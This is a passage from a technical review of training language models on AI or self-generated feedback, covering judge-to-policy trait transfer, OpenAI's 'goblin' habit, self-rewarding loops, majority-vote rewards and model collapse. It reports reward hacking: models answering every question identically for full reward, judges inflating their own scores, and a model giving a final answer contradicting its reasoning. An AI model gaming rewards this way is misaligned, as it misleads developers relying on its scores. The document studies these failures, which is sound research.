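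In a second round, the gap between the normal and swapped copies grew by 42–65% when the model learned by imitating the preferred sequences, but shrank for all three animals with Direct Preference Optimization. Magistrali and colleagues say in their abstract that the transmitted traits strengthen over rounds, which is true only of the imitation method.

Subtracting the neutral judge's score also isolates the bias, which ordinary training does not do. When the researchers used a more typical judge, which compared two sequences and chose one, an instruction to love the animal did not reliably move the student in the intended direction.

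### How a judge's score can carry a trait

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the subtraction and used a standard GRPO setup. Their policies, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The judge was the same base model as the policy, with a preference for one animal added by instruction or fine-tuning. The reward was the log probability the judge assigned to the list. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal.

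For each list $c$, let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores. Let $k(c)$ measure how far an update that makes the list more likely also shifts the policy's preference towards the first judge's animal. To a first approximation, the first training step separates the twins' preferences by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_c d(c)\,k(c).$$

For a trait to pass from the judge to the policy, the judge must score some lists differently because of its animal, and those lists must move the policy towards that trait. The judges did favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and some favoured larger numbers. If the lists that a judge favours do not consistently shift the policy's preference, their effects cancel and the trait does not pass.

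Transfer occurred in 17 of the 46 combinations of policy, judge, type of list and animal pair that Kim and Choi could test. The effects were small. In those 17 cases, the policy's relative preference for the two animals differed between the twins by roughly 2% to 18%, and its sampled answers rarely changed. When the researchers gave both twins the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges, the effect disappeared in both combinations they tried.

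Judges built on a model from another family also scored the lists differently depending on their animal, but they favoured different lists. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination that used these judges. A judge that shares the policy's base model may therefore be the riskiest choice for this kind of inheritance, although the experiment used only very small models.

They then replaced the animals with a liking for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of twelve combinations showed a clear shift, but in two of them the policy moved away from the judge's disposition. The policy's choice of how to describe its own manner changed by at most about one percentage point. This effect is much weaker than the loss of the former-state capitals, but a rubric or a reading of the training data would not reveal it.

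### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that spread through several generations of a commercial model. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT users complained that it had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics and found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. By GPT-5.4, the increase was large enough to prompt another investigation.

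OpenAI offered a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task and traced the mentions to a reward meant to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

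OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but as mentions increased under that instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The form of an answer had carried over to other prompts, as long answers did in Yue and Vance's experiment.

Reuse of the model's own outputs probably helped the habit of mentioning creatures persist. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits a loop in which a model is rewarded for a habit, repeats it more often, and is then trained on its own answers. OpenAI did not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the reused outputs, which would have shown how much they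 contributed. It also did not say whether a language model produced the reward, so this may not be AI feedback in the strict sense.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. Users and employees had noticed the habit because the word was so odd. They would find it much harder to notice that a model had stopped answering questions about former states, because each refusal would look like ordinary caution.

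## Models that grade their own answers

A verbal habit can persist when developers train a new model on an old model's answers, as happened with the goblins. The feedback loop is tighter when one model both writes and grades the answers, because each round of training then changes the policy and the judge together. Researchers reported steady improvement in the first experiments of this kind. Later experiments ran longer and used answer keys to check the results, and many of the models collapsed.

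### Three iterations of self-rewarding

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues argued that a frozen reward model limits how far a policy can improve, so they let the policy grade its own answers. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to follow instructions by imitating 3,200 answers that people had written. They also trained it to judge answers, using 1,630 worked evaluations. A model wrote these evaluations, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

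The scoring prompt awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before the model had any training as a judge, its scores under this prompt agreed with human preferences on 65.1% of pairs, compared with 26.6% under a prompt that described the five-point scale as a multiple-choice question.

In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new requests. The policy wrote four answers to each request and scored every answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless their scores were tied. The researchers then trained the policy on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

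DPO works backwards from the rule that, under a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, a score gap of $z$ multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^{z/\tau}$. It calculates the gap from the policy itself. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the implied gap is

$$z = \tau\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right],$$

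and training adjusts the policy to raise $\sigma(z)$, the implied probability of the recorded preference. Yuan and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1. If training doubles the odds of the preferred answer, $z$ is then only 0.07 and $\sigma(z)$ about 52%, so the optimiser keeps pushing. Each pair records only which answer won, so a win by 4.3 points to 4 counts as much as a win by 5 to 1.

The first of the three iterations used only the starting data. The second and third used the model's own judgments, in the form of 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs respectively.

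### Who measured the gains

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with people | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged the comparisons used to calculate the win rates. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found that later iterations had a larger advantage over a baseline trained only on human-written answers. Judgments made outside the training loop therefore also showed an improvement. But the average answer more than doubled in length, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped the later models win.

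Scores on the two tests with answer keys, in mathematics and science, fell slightly while the win rate doubled. Yuan and colleagues consider most of the benchmark results roughly stable, and they had expected little improvement because their training requests had little to do with those tests.

Most of the model's improvement at judging also came from outside the loop. The worked evaluations, which the researchers had filtered by human rankings, raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training added three points. The researchers also used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions of the policy and help decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method could lead to reward hacking, and they ran no safety evaluation.

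### Training the judge as well

In that loop, the model's judging improved only as a side effect of learning to answer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step that trains the judge directly. The model writes seven answers to each request and 11 judgments of each answer. For the answer whose scores vary most, the model compares the judgments in pairs and decides which one in each pair applied the scoring rules better. The best and worst judgments then form a preference pair, so DPO can train the model to judge the same way it trains the model to answer.

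The researchers also tried to stop answers from getting longer by selecting them differently, treating nearly equal scores as ties and favouring the shorter answer. With their setting of 0.4, if the best answer to a request scored 5 and the worst scored 3, the preferred answer was the shortest one scoring at least 4.2, and the rejected answer was the longest one scoring at most 3.8.

Over four rounds, this method raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so the change in selection controlled length. GPT-4 again judged the answers.

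Meanwhile, the model's own scores rose toward the maximum, so they gave less information about which answers were better. After each round of judge training, the model graded a set of answers from the original Llama model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, although the original model had written all the answers. The likely cause was how the model chose between judgments. When two judgments gave different scores, it initially chose the higher-scoring one 63% of the time, and a round later it did so 98% of the time. Training therefore rewarded the judge for giving higher scores.

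The comparisons also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first, and the researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. It isn't clear that better judging explains the higher win rate. GPT-4 agreed with each final model's choice of the best and worst of several answers 64.5% of the time with judge training and 64.4% without. The difference was larger on pairs for which GPT-4 had chosen the winner, where agreement was 57.4% with judge training and 53.0% without.

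A model's labels can also be inconsistent, because it may rank the same answers differently from one round to the next. *CREAM* (2024) weakens the preference labels when this happens. The table shows some of its results with a Llama 3 model after two rounds of self-training. It includes two versions of self-rewarding, one that computes scores from the model's probabilities with the DPO formula and one that gives the model a scoring prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' method.

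| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 78.4 | 80.1 | 86.4 |
| Self-rewarding, from probabilities | 77.5 | 81.2 | 87.3 |
| Self-rewarding, from a prompt | 79.0 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| CREAM | 81.7 | 83.4 | 90.2 |

The fall on GSM8K is less than a point, too small to mean much by itself. But with the scoring prompt, results on the two science tests fell by about four and six points. CREAM improved on all three tests. Consistency is still a limited safeguard, because a model can be perfectly consistent while repeating the same mistake in every round.

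### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can grade its own solutions to a mathematics problem without writing any judgments. It solves the problem several times, and the most common final answer becomes the answer key. Solutions that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This can work because correct solutions share the same final answer, while mistakes often differ. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Most of its solutions are wrong, but with enough samples the right answer will almost always be the most common.

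The method fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose each sample gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right answer otherwise. With nine samples, the wrong answer wins the vote about 73% of the time. If it wins five to four, each wrong solution gets a reward of 1 and each right solution gets 0. GRPO converts these rewards into weights of about +0.9 and −1.1, so the update makes the wrong answer more common and more likely to win the next vote.

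| Chance that one sample is wrong | Chance that nine votes choose wrongly |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 73% |
| 0.7 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 98% |

When each sample is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one, taking more samples makes the majority vote wrong more often. If each sample has a 0.6 chance of being wrong, a vote of 33 chooses the wrong answer about 88% of the time. If that chance is below 0.5, the same process favours the right answer. Once all the samples agree, every solution gets the same reward, so the question no longer affects the update. Each question therefore has two fixed points, one right and one wrong, and the initial majority largely determines which one training reaches.

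### When every question gets the same answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Each vote counted 32 of the model's solutions to a problem. The researchers trained the model separately on three collections of problems and tested it on recent competition problems that were not in any of the collections. Its peak accuracy was roughly double the untrained model's with all three collections, and with two of them it matched that of a model trained with the answer key.

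The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 difficult problems. Accuracy initially rose about as fast as with the answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level eventually reached with the answer key, and then fell sharply. At the same time, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Longer training on one of the easier collections also ended in collapse.

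If a policy gives the same answer to every question, every vote is unanimous and the policy earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that such a policy is therefore optimal for their training objective. Training can also reach it more easily than a consistently correct policy, because it doesn't require solving the problems.

The number of problems seems to matter. When the researchers trained the model on 30 competition problems, it settled on one answer for each and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that once the model answered all 30 consistently, it had nothing more to learn from, whereas a large collection keeps supplying problems on which its answers still vary. The model can remove all of that variation by giving the same answer to every problem.

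The same failure has appeared outside mathematics. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Only models that specialised in mathematics kept benefiting from the vote. Those models had been trained on far more mathematics before reinforcement learning began, and their correct answers probably won more of the early votes.

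Rewards for confidence can collapse, as voting does. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with two such rewards, and all three collapsed on a validation set of 5,000 mathematics questions. One of the confidence rewards, called self-certainty, is higher when the model is more certain of the words it chooses. The other rewards low entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on few possible words. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) mathematically studies a similar reward, the log probability that a model gives to its own answer.

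In one example, the problem asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a fraction, which is 142. The model trained with voting simplified the fraction correctly, wrote that 109 + 33 = 142, and then answered 0. Its reasoning still worked, but training had led it to give a final answer that didn't follow from that reasoning. The model trained for low entropy repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Repetition earns a high reward in that training because each repeated word is easy to predict.

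### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Models trained on their own majority votes can improve even on problems they tend to get wrong, although a wrong vote rewards a wrong answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by the combined effect of a batch of problems. All the problems in a batch contribute to one update of the same parameters, and in their experiments a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but to a first approximation the update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

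In this account, the outcome depends on whether the errors push the model in a common direction. If 76 wrong labels each push the parameters by one unit in unrelated directions, the pushes largely cancel and add up to only about $\sqrt{76}$, or 8.7 units. If they all point the same way, they add up to 76 units. Correct labels share a direction because the same reasoning habits help on many problems, so in a large batch their effect outgrows that of unrelated errors.

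Wilson and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine between each reward's expected update and the update from the answer key. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. These figures come from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model before training. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

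| Reward | Answers graded wrongly | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key with more errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Length of the answer | – | −0.42 |

The length-based errors marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. At the same error rate as the random errors, they turned the update most of the way from the correct direction. This result fits Yue and Vance's finding that a judge's mistakes about single answers affected only those questions, while mistakes about a kind of question spread to other questions.

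Majority votes had a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, on all five models that Wilson and colleagues measured. Rahman and colleagues' results with deliberately false labels are consistent with this. They replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent mistake on each problem, much as a wrong majority vote would. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, but Llama models did worse when 50% or more were replaced.

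But voting can give a good direction at each step and still produce a weaker final model than the answer key does. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 steps with each reward and tested it on 500 other problems. Single-answer accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with voting and 26 with the answer key. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers rose by less than 3 points with voting and 10 with the answer key. So voting mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by a vote.

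This theory is most convincing for early training, because the 20 steps ended long before the point at which Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed, and Wilson and colleagues don't analyse later training. Even in those 20 steps, errors accumulated slightly faster over nine steps than unrelated errors would. The gap between the vote reward and true accuracy also grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the vote-trained run, but barely changed in the run trained with the answer key. The theory may also explain why collapse is so destructive. If a policy starts to favour one final answer on every problem, its errors share a direction, and a larger batch no longer cancels them.

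### Slower teachers and rephrased questions

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174), with correct answers, was enough to choose a good stopping point. The model still trains without labels, but choosing when to stop requires an outside signal, in this case the labelled problems.

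They also tried taking the vote from the untrained model and keeping it fixed, as Yue and Vance later did for factual questions. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with the updated vote. In another test, they kept only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, where the majority is more often right. The model continued to improve over three passes through these problems and did about as well as one trained with the answer key on the full collection. The researchers could choose the easy problems without labels, by measuring how strongly the model's samples agreed.

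But a fixed vote can't improve with the policy. Wilson and colleagues report that labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current policy but reproduced much less of the update that the answer key would have given.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried a compromise in which the votes come from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the policy. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the policy's. The policy's share is 1% at first, so the weight of the teacher's original parameters halves in about 69 steps. The policy's share then falls to 0.01% or less, and at 0.01% the halving would take about 6,900 steps. A sudden change in the policy therefore has little immediate effect on the votes used to grade it.

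They also tried having a larger model rephrase each problem. The policy's vote on each version became the answer key for the other. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is harder.

| Reward | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
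| Answer key | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |
| Self-certainty | 44.8 | 35.4 | 8.9 |
| Low entropy | 82.8 | 43.4 | 12.8 |
| Majority vote | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Vote on rephrased questions | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Vote by slow teacher | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Both remedies | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |

Training with the slow teacher remained stable in all the experiments. It produced higher accuracy than training with the answer key on GSM8K, the easiest test, but lower accuracy on the two competitions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, keeping the teacher fixed instead of updating it lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 88.4% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 51.7% on AMC.

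Rephrasing was less reliable, as it prevented collapse on an easier collection but not on DAPO. Some of its benefit may have come from training on more questions. On the easier collection, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.5% on GSM8K with an ordinary vote over the original and rephrased questions, and 93.7% when the answers to each version served as the key for the other. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on a problem's wording, but it can't catch a model that answers 0 to everything, because its answers to both versions agree.

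The slow teacher doesn't remove that solution either. If the policy and the teacher both answer 0 to every question, they agree perfectly, and another round changes nothing. The delay makes this state harder to reach, and the runs that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues plotted lasted only about 300 steps. A tool check could rule out this state for some problems. A program that recomputed the fraction would return 142 however many samples answered 0, because its result doesn't depend on the policy.

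Rahman and colleagues instead changed the model before reinforcement learning. A small Llama model already trained to follow instructions did not improve under the majority-vote reward. They took the base version of the same model, trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then had it imitate worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. This model improved under the same reward, but it did not when they replaced the worked reasoning with only the solutions to the same problems. The researchers had supplied an outside signal, the verified reasoning, before the loop began.

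## Proofs that self-training settles, and where it settles

Self-grading models have both improved and collapsed in experiments, so a proof of how such a loop behaves would be valuable. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* claims to give the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, and concludes that the process robustly overcomes a poor starting model. Its main theorem is about the model's confidence in the answers it already prefers, and holds whether or not those answers are right.

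### What the self-rewarding theorem bounds

In round $t$ the reward for an answer is its log probability under the current policy,

$$r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x),$$

so an answer scores higher the more likely the model already was to write it. The model writes two answers to each of $n$ prompts, and a form of DPO fits the next policy to the differences in reward. A KL penalty keeps that policy close to the previous round's policy, not to the original model. The loop receives no labels from people, answer keys or other models.

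Call the single most likely answer to a prompt the model's favourite, written $y_t^*(x)$. The theorem tracks a quantity called the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If the model gives its favourite a probability of 50% on every prompt, $\kappa$ is 2. If the favourite has a probability of 90% on half the prompts and 1% on the rest, $\kappa$ is about 51. Long answers make $\kappa$ very large, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A favourite of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

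When $\kappa_0$ is large, one round may not be enough. The paper proves that for some problems, every self-rewarding algorithm leaves the model with a favourite at or below 50% on at least a share of prompts proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from. The proof constructs a hard case in which nearly all prompts carry no information. On the others, many answers are almost equally likely and one is about twice as likely as each of the rest, so an algorithm needs many samples to find it.

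The 50% threshold matters because greedy decoding always finds a favourite above it but can miss one below it. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 40%, and two other answers have 30% each and both begin with the same word, which is different from the favourite's first word. That shared word has a probability of 60%, so greedy decoding starts with it and never reaches the favourite.

The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With high probability, and again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

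$$F_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad B_T = \frac{1}{\sqrt c}+\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives to a favourite on any prompt in any round. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between a favourite and its closest rival. More samples shrink the whole bound, and more rounds shrink the term that contains $\kappa_0$.

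This is a stability guarantee. The favourite $y_T^*$ is the answer to which the final model gives the highest probability, and the proof measures performance by the log probability that the starting model gives to an answer. In this theorem, a "poor" starting model is an unconfident one. A model that gives wrong answers with 99% confidence has a $\kappa_0$ of about 1.01, close to the best possible value of 1, while a model that gives right answers with 30% confidence has a $\kappa_0$ of 3.3. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds are not meant to fit an external preference, but still concludes that "even an initially ill-conditioned model can be reliably aligned". That does not follow unless the model's favourites are good.

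### The same update applied to a wrong answer

With unlimited samples, we can write down the update exactly. The paper's symbol for the KL penalty changes meaning between formulas, so let $\tau$ again be the penalty's strength. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model leans towards the wrong one.

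| Rounds | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Swapping the column headings would turn this failure into a success. The theorem's measure doesn't distinguish the two cases, because in both the model's probability concentrates on its most likely response.

The update makes the model more confident without changing how it ranks its answers. After enough rounds, the model nearly always gives the answer to which the starting model gave the highest probability. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of prompts on which that answer was right. Suppose each of 100 questions has two possible answers, and the starting model gives the right one a probability of 60% on 70 questions and 40% on the other 30. Sampled accuracy starts at 54% and rises towards 70%. If the right answer has a probability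 of 60% on only 40 questions and 40% on the other 60, accuracy starts at 48% and falls towards 40%. This may explain why self-rewarding often helps capable models, but the explanation depends on the quality of the starting model, which the theorem doesn't measure.

When answers are long, self-training can settle on a wrong conclusion even if the model usually reaches the right one, because it favours the single most probable text. Suppose the model reaches the right conclusion 60% of the time, in 20 different wordings with a probability of 3% each. One wording of a wrong answer has a probability of 10%, and the remaining 30% is spread thinly over many other texts. With $\tau = 1$, the total probability of the right conclusion rises to 64% after one round, so a developer who tested the model only then would see an improvement. It falls to 14% after two rounds and about 0.1% after three. A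 majority vote over final answers would have favoured the right conclusion at the start, because it counts all 20 wordings together.

In real training, all prompts share the same parameters, so an update on one question can change the favourite answer to another. The exact formula ignores such effects.

The moving reference is part of the problem. Let $L_t$ be the logarithm of the odds in favour of the wrong answer. When each round's policy becomes the next reference, $L_{t+1} = (1+1/\tau)L_t$, so any initial lean grows without limit. If the reference stays at the original model, the recurrence becomes

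$$L_{t+1} = L_0 + \frac{L_t}{\tau}.$$

This has the same form as the error recurrence $e(t+1) = a\,e(t) + b$, with carry-over $a = 1/\tau$. It converges for $\tau$ above 1, and for $\tau = 2$ the probability of the wrong answer settles at 0.69 instead of approaching 1. A fixed reference can therefore stop the sharpening partway, but it keeps the model near its starting point rather than near the truth.

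*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar result for a majority-vote reward, titled "Model Collapse". According to this proposition, training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, and if that answer is wrong, the result is reward hacking. Unlike the self-rewarding theorem, the proposition compares the end point with the correct answer. It is a simplification, because a vote over a few samples sometimes goes against the most likely answer, and a KL penalty towards the original model keeps the probability below 1. With $\tau = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% and always wins the vote would settle at 80%.

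Zhang, Yao and colleagues instead reward reasoning whose intermediate steps already point to its final answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, an average of 82% of the intermediate steps pointed to the final answer when it was correct, and 24% when it was wrong. They also state a guarantee that the true reward will rise, assuming that their reward ranks the more consistent answer highest and seldom mistakes wrong reasoning for right. These assumptions connect the judge to the facts, which the self-rewarding theorem's premises do not, but the measurements support them only for the models and tasks tested. The new reward stayed accurate for longer than majority voting did, but the gain in final accuracy was small. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.2% on a mathematics test with the new reward, 67.8% with voting and 67.4% with GRPO and the answer key.

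### What the assumptions leave for iteration to do

The self-rewarding theorem's main result, that repeated rounds remove the influence of a large $\kappa_0$, is also limited by the theorem's own terms. The minimum confidence $c$ covers every round, including the one before training starts. Every favourite of the starting model therefore has a probability of at least $c$, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$.

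That limits what iteration can achieve in the bound. After one round, $B_T$ is $1/\sqrt c + \sqrt{\kappa_0}$, which is at most $2/\sqrt c$. After infinitely many rounds it is $1/\sqrt c$. Repeating the process therefore improves the stated bound by a factor of two at most. The paper also gives a formula for the number of rounds needed to make the starting model's influence negligible, proportional to

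$$\frac{\log(c\kappa_0)}{\log(1+\sqrt{nc})}.$$

Since $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1, its logarithm is at most 0, so the number of rounds the formula requires is always less than one. These definitions come from the version dated 4 February 2026 and could change in a later version.

The contraction argument has the same weakness. The proof derives a recurrence of the form

$$\kappa_t \le M_0 + K\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}}, \qquad M_0 = 1+\frac1c,$$

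where $K$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Because a square root flattens out, repeatedly applying the right side leads to a single value $U$, with

$$\sqrt U = \frac{K+\sqrt{K^2+4M_0}}{2}.$$

Near $U$, each round multiplies the distance to $U$ by $K/(2\sqrt U)$, which is less than 1. But $U$ is always larger than $1/c$, and the definition of $c$ already keeps every $\kappa_t$ at or below $1/c$. For example, if $c = 0.1$ and $K = 2$, the recurrence converges to about 20, although $\kappa_t$ can never exceed 10.

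Only this ceiling on $\kappa$ contracts. The policy update itself, at least in the exact version, moves models further apart. If one model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.49 and another with probability 0.51, then after enough rounds the first gives the right answer almost every time and the second almost never.

Before a simplifying step, the proof contains a tighter inequality in which the ceiling on $\kappa$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows. A theorem built on that inequality might show a real benefit from repeated rounds, though it would still be a bound on confidence.

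For long answers, the required sample sizes are also impractically large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds $1/(\gamma^2\delta^2 c)$. For the 100-token favourite with a probability of 1 in 38,000, a margin of 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 0.5, each round would need about 15 million examples. The last iteration of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment used 6,942 preference pairs. The theorem also assumes that the best policy is among those that training can choose. The paper extends it to simple models that score answers with a weighted sum of fixed features, but leaves transformers, the architecture of current language models, as an open problem.

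The paper presents earlier self-rewarding experiments as consistent with its theory, because performance rose quickly and then levelled off. Yuan and colleagues' results only weakly support this. Their model's win rate rose by about 5 percentage points in each of the two rounds of self-training, without levelling off, and the model graded its answers with a scoring prompt instead of log probabilities.

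### Retraining on nothing but the model's own output

A self-training loop can lose information even without a reward. Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "model collapse" for the degradation that occurs when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. Their best-known paper on it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples shrinks toward zero spread. Each round draws numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. A finite sample tends to understate the spread slightly, so the curve tends to narrow from round to round. Larger samples slow the narrowing but do not prevent it. With 10 numbers per round, the expected standard deviation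 after 100 rounds is about 6% of the original, and with 100 numbers per round it is about 78%.

This loop settles at a fixed point, which is a curve with no width that produces the same number every time. Which number that is depends on chance, because the centre of the curve moves at random from round to round.

### Adding real data in every round

Bertrand and colleagues then mix real data back in. For each real example, the next model also learns from $\lambda$ examples written by the current one. It chooses parameters $\theta'$ to maximise

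$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log p_{\theta'}(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\theta_t}}[\log p_{\theta'}(x)].$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that best fit the real data. They are a fixed point for any $\lambda$. By definition, no other parameters fit the real data better, and if the current model has parameters $\theta^*$, none fit the model's own output better either. So $\theta^*$ is optimal for both parts of the objective.

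Whether the loop returns to $\theta^*$ after a small disturbance depends on the mixture. Bertrand and colleagues prove that it does when

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac12.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the best model and the real data, $\alpha$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the model moves away from $\theta^*$, and $L$ measures how much that sharpness varies between examples. If the best model matches the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the condition requires more than two real examples for every synthetic one.

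*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) later relaxed this condition to allow any share of synthetic data, as long as the best model is close enough to the real data. The table shows how much of the distance from $\theta^*$ carries over to the next round in each proof when $\varepsilon$ is 0.

| Synthetic share of the data | Carry-over in the 2023 proof | Carry-over in the 2024 proof |
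|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 50% | no guarantee | 0.50 |
| 90% | no guarantee | 0.90 |

In the newer proof, the fraction of the error that carries over from one round to the next equals the synthetic share of the data. If a tenth of the data is real, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, and it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the original error. With finite samples, each round also adds some new error, so the model stays near $\theta^*$ without reaching it.

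Experiments with image models broadly agree with the proofs. Bertrand and colleagues retrained several models on small photographs and faces, and all of them deteriorated when trained only on synthetic images. One diffusion model remained stable on the photographs even when half the images were synthetic, a larger share than the 2023 proof allows. On the faces, the same type of model was stable only when less than a third of the images were synthetic.

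Real data anchors this loop, so the model converges to the best available imitation of that data. This guarantees alignment only if the designers want the model to imitate the data. If the data contains a common misconception, the best imitation repeats it.

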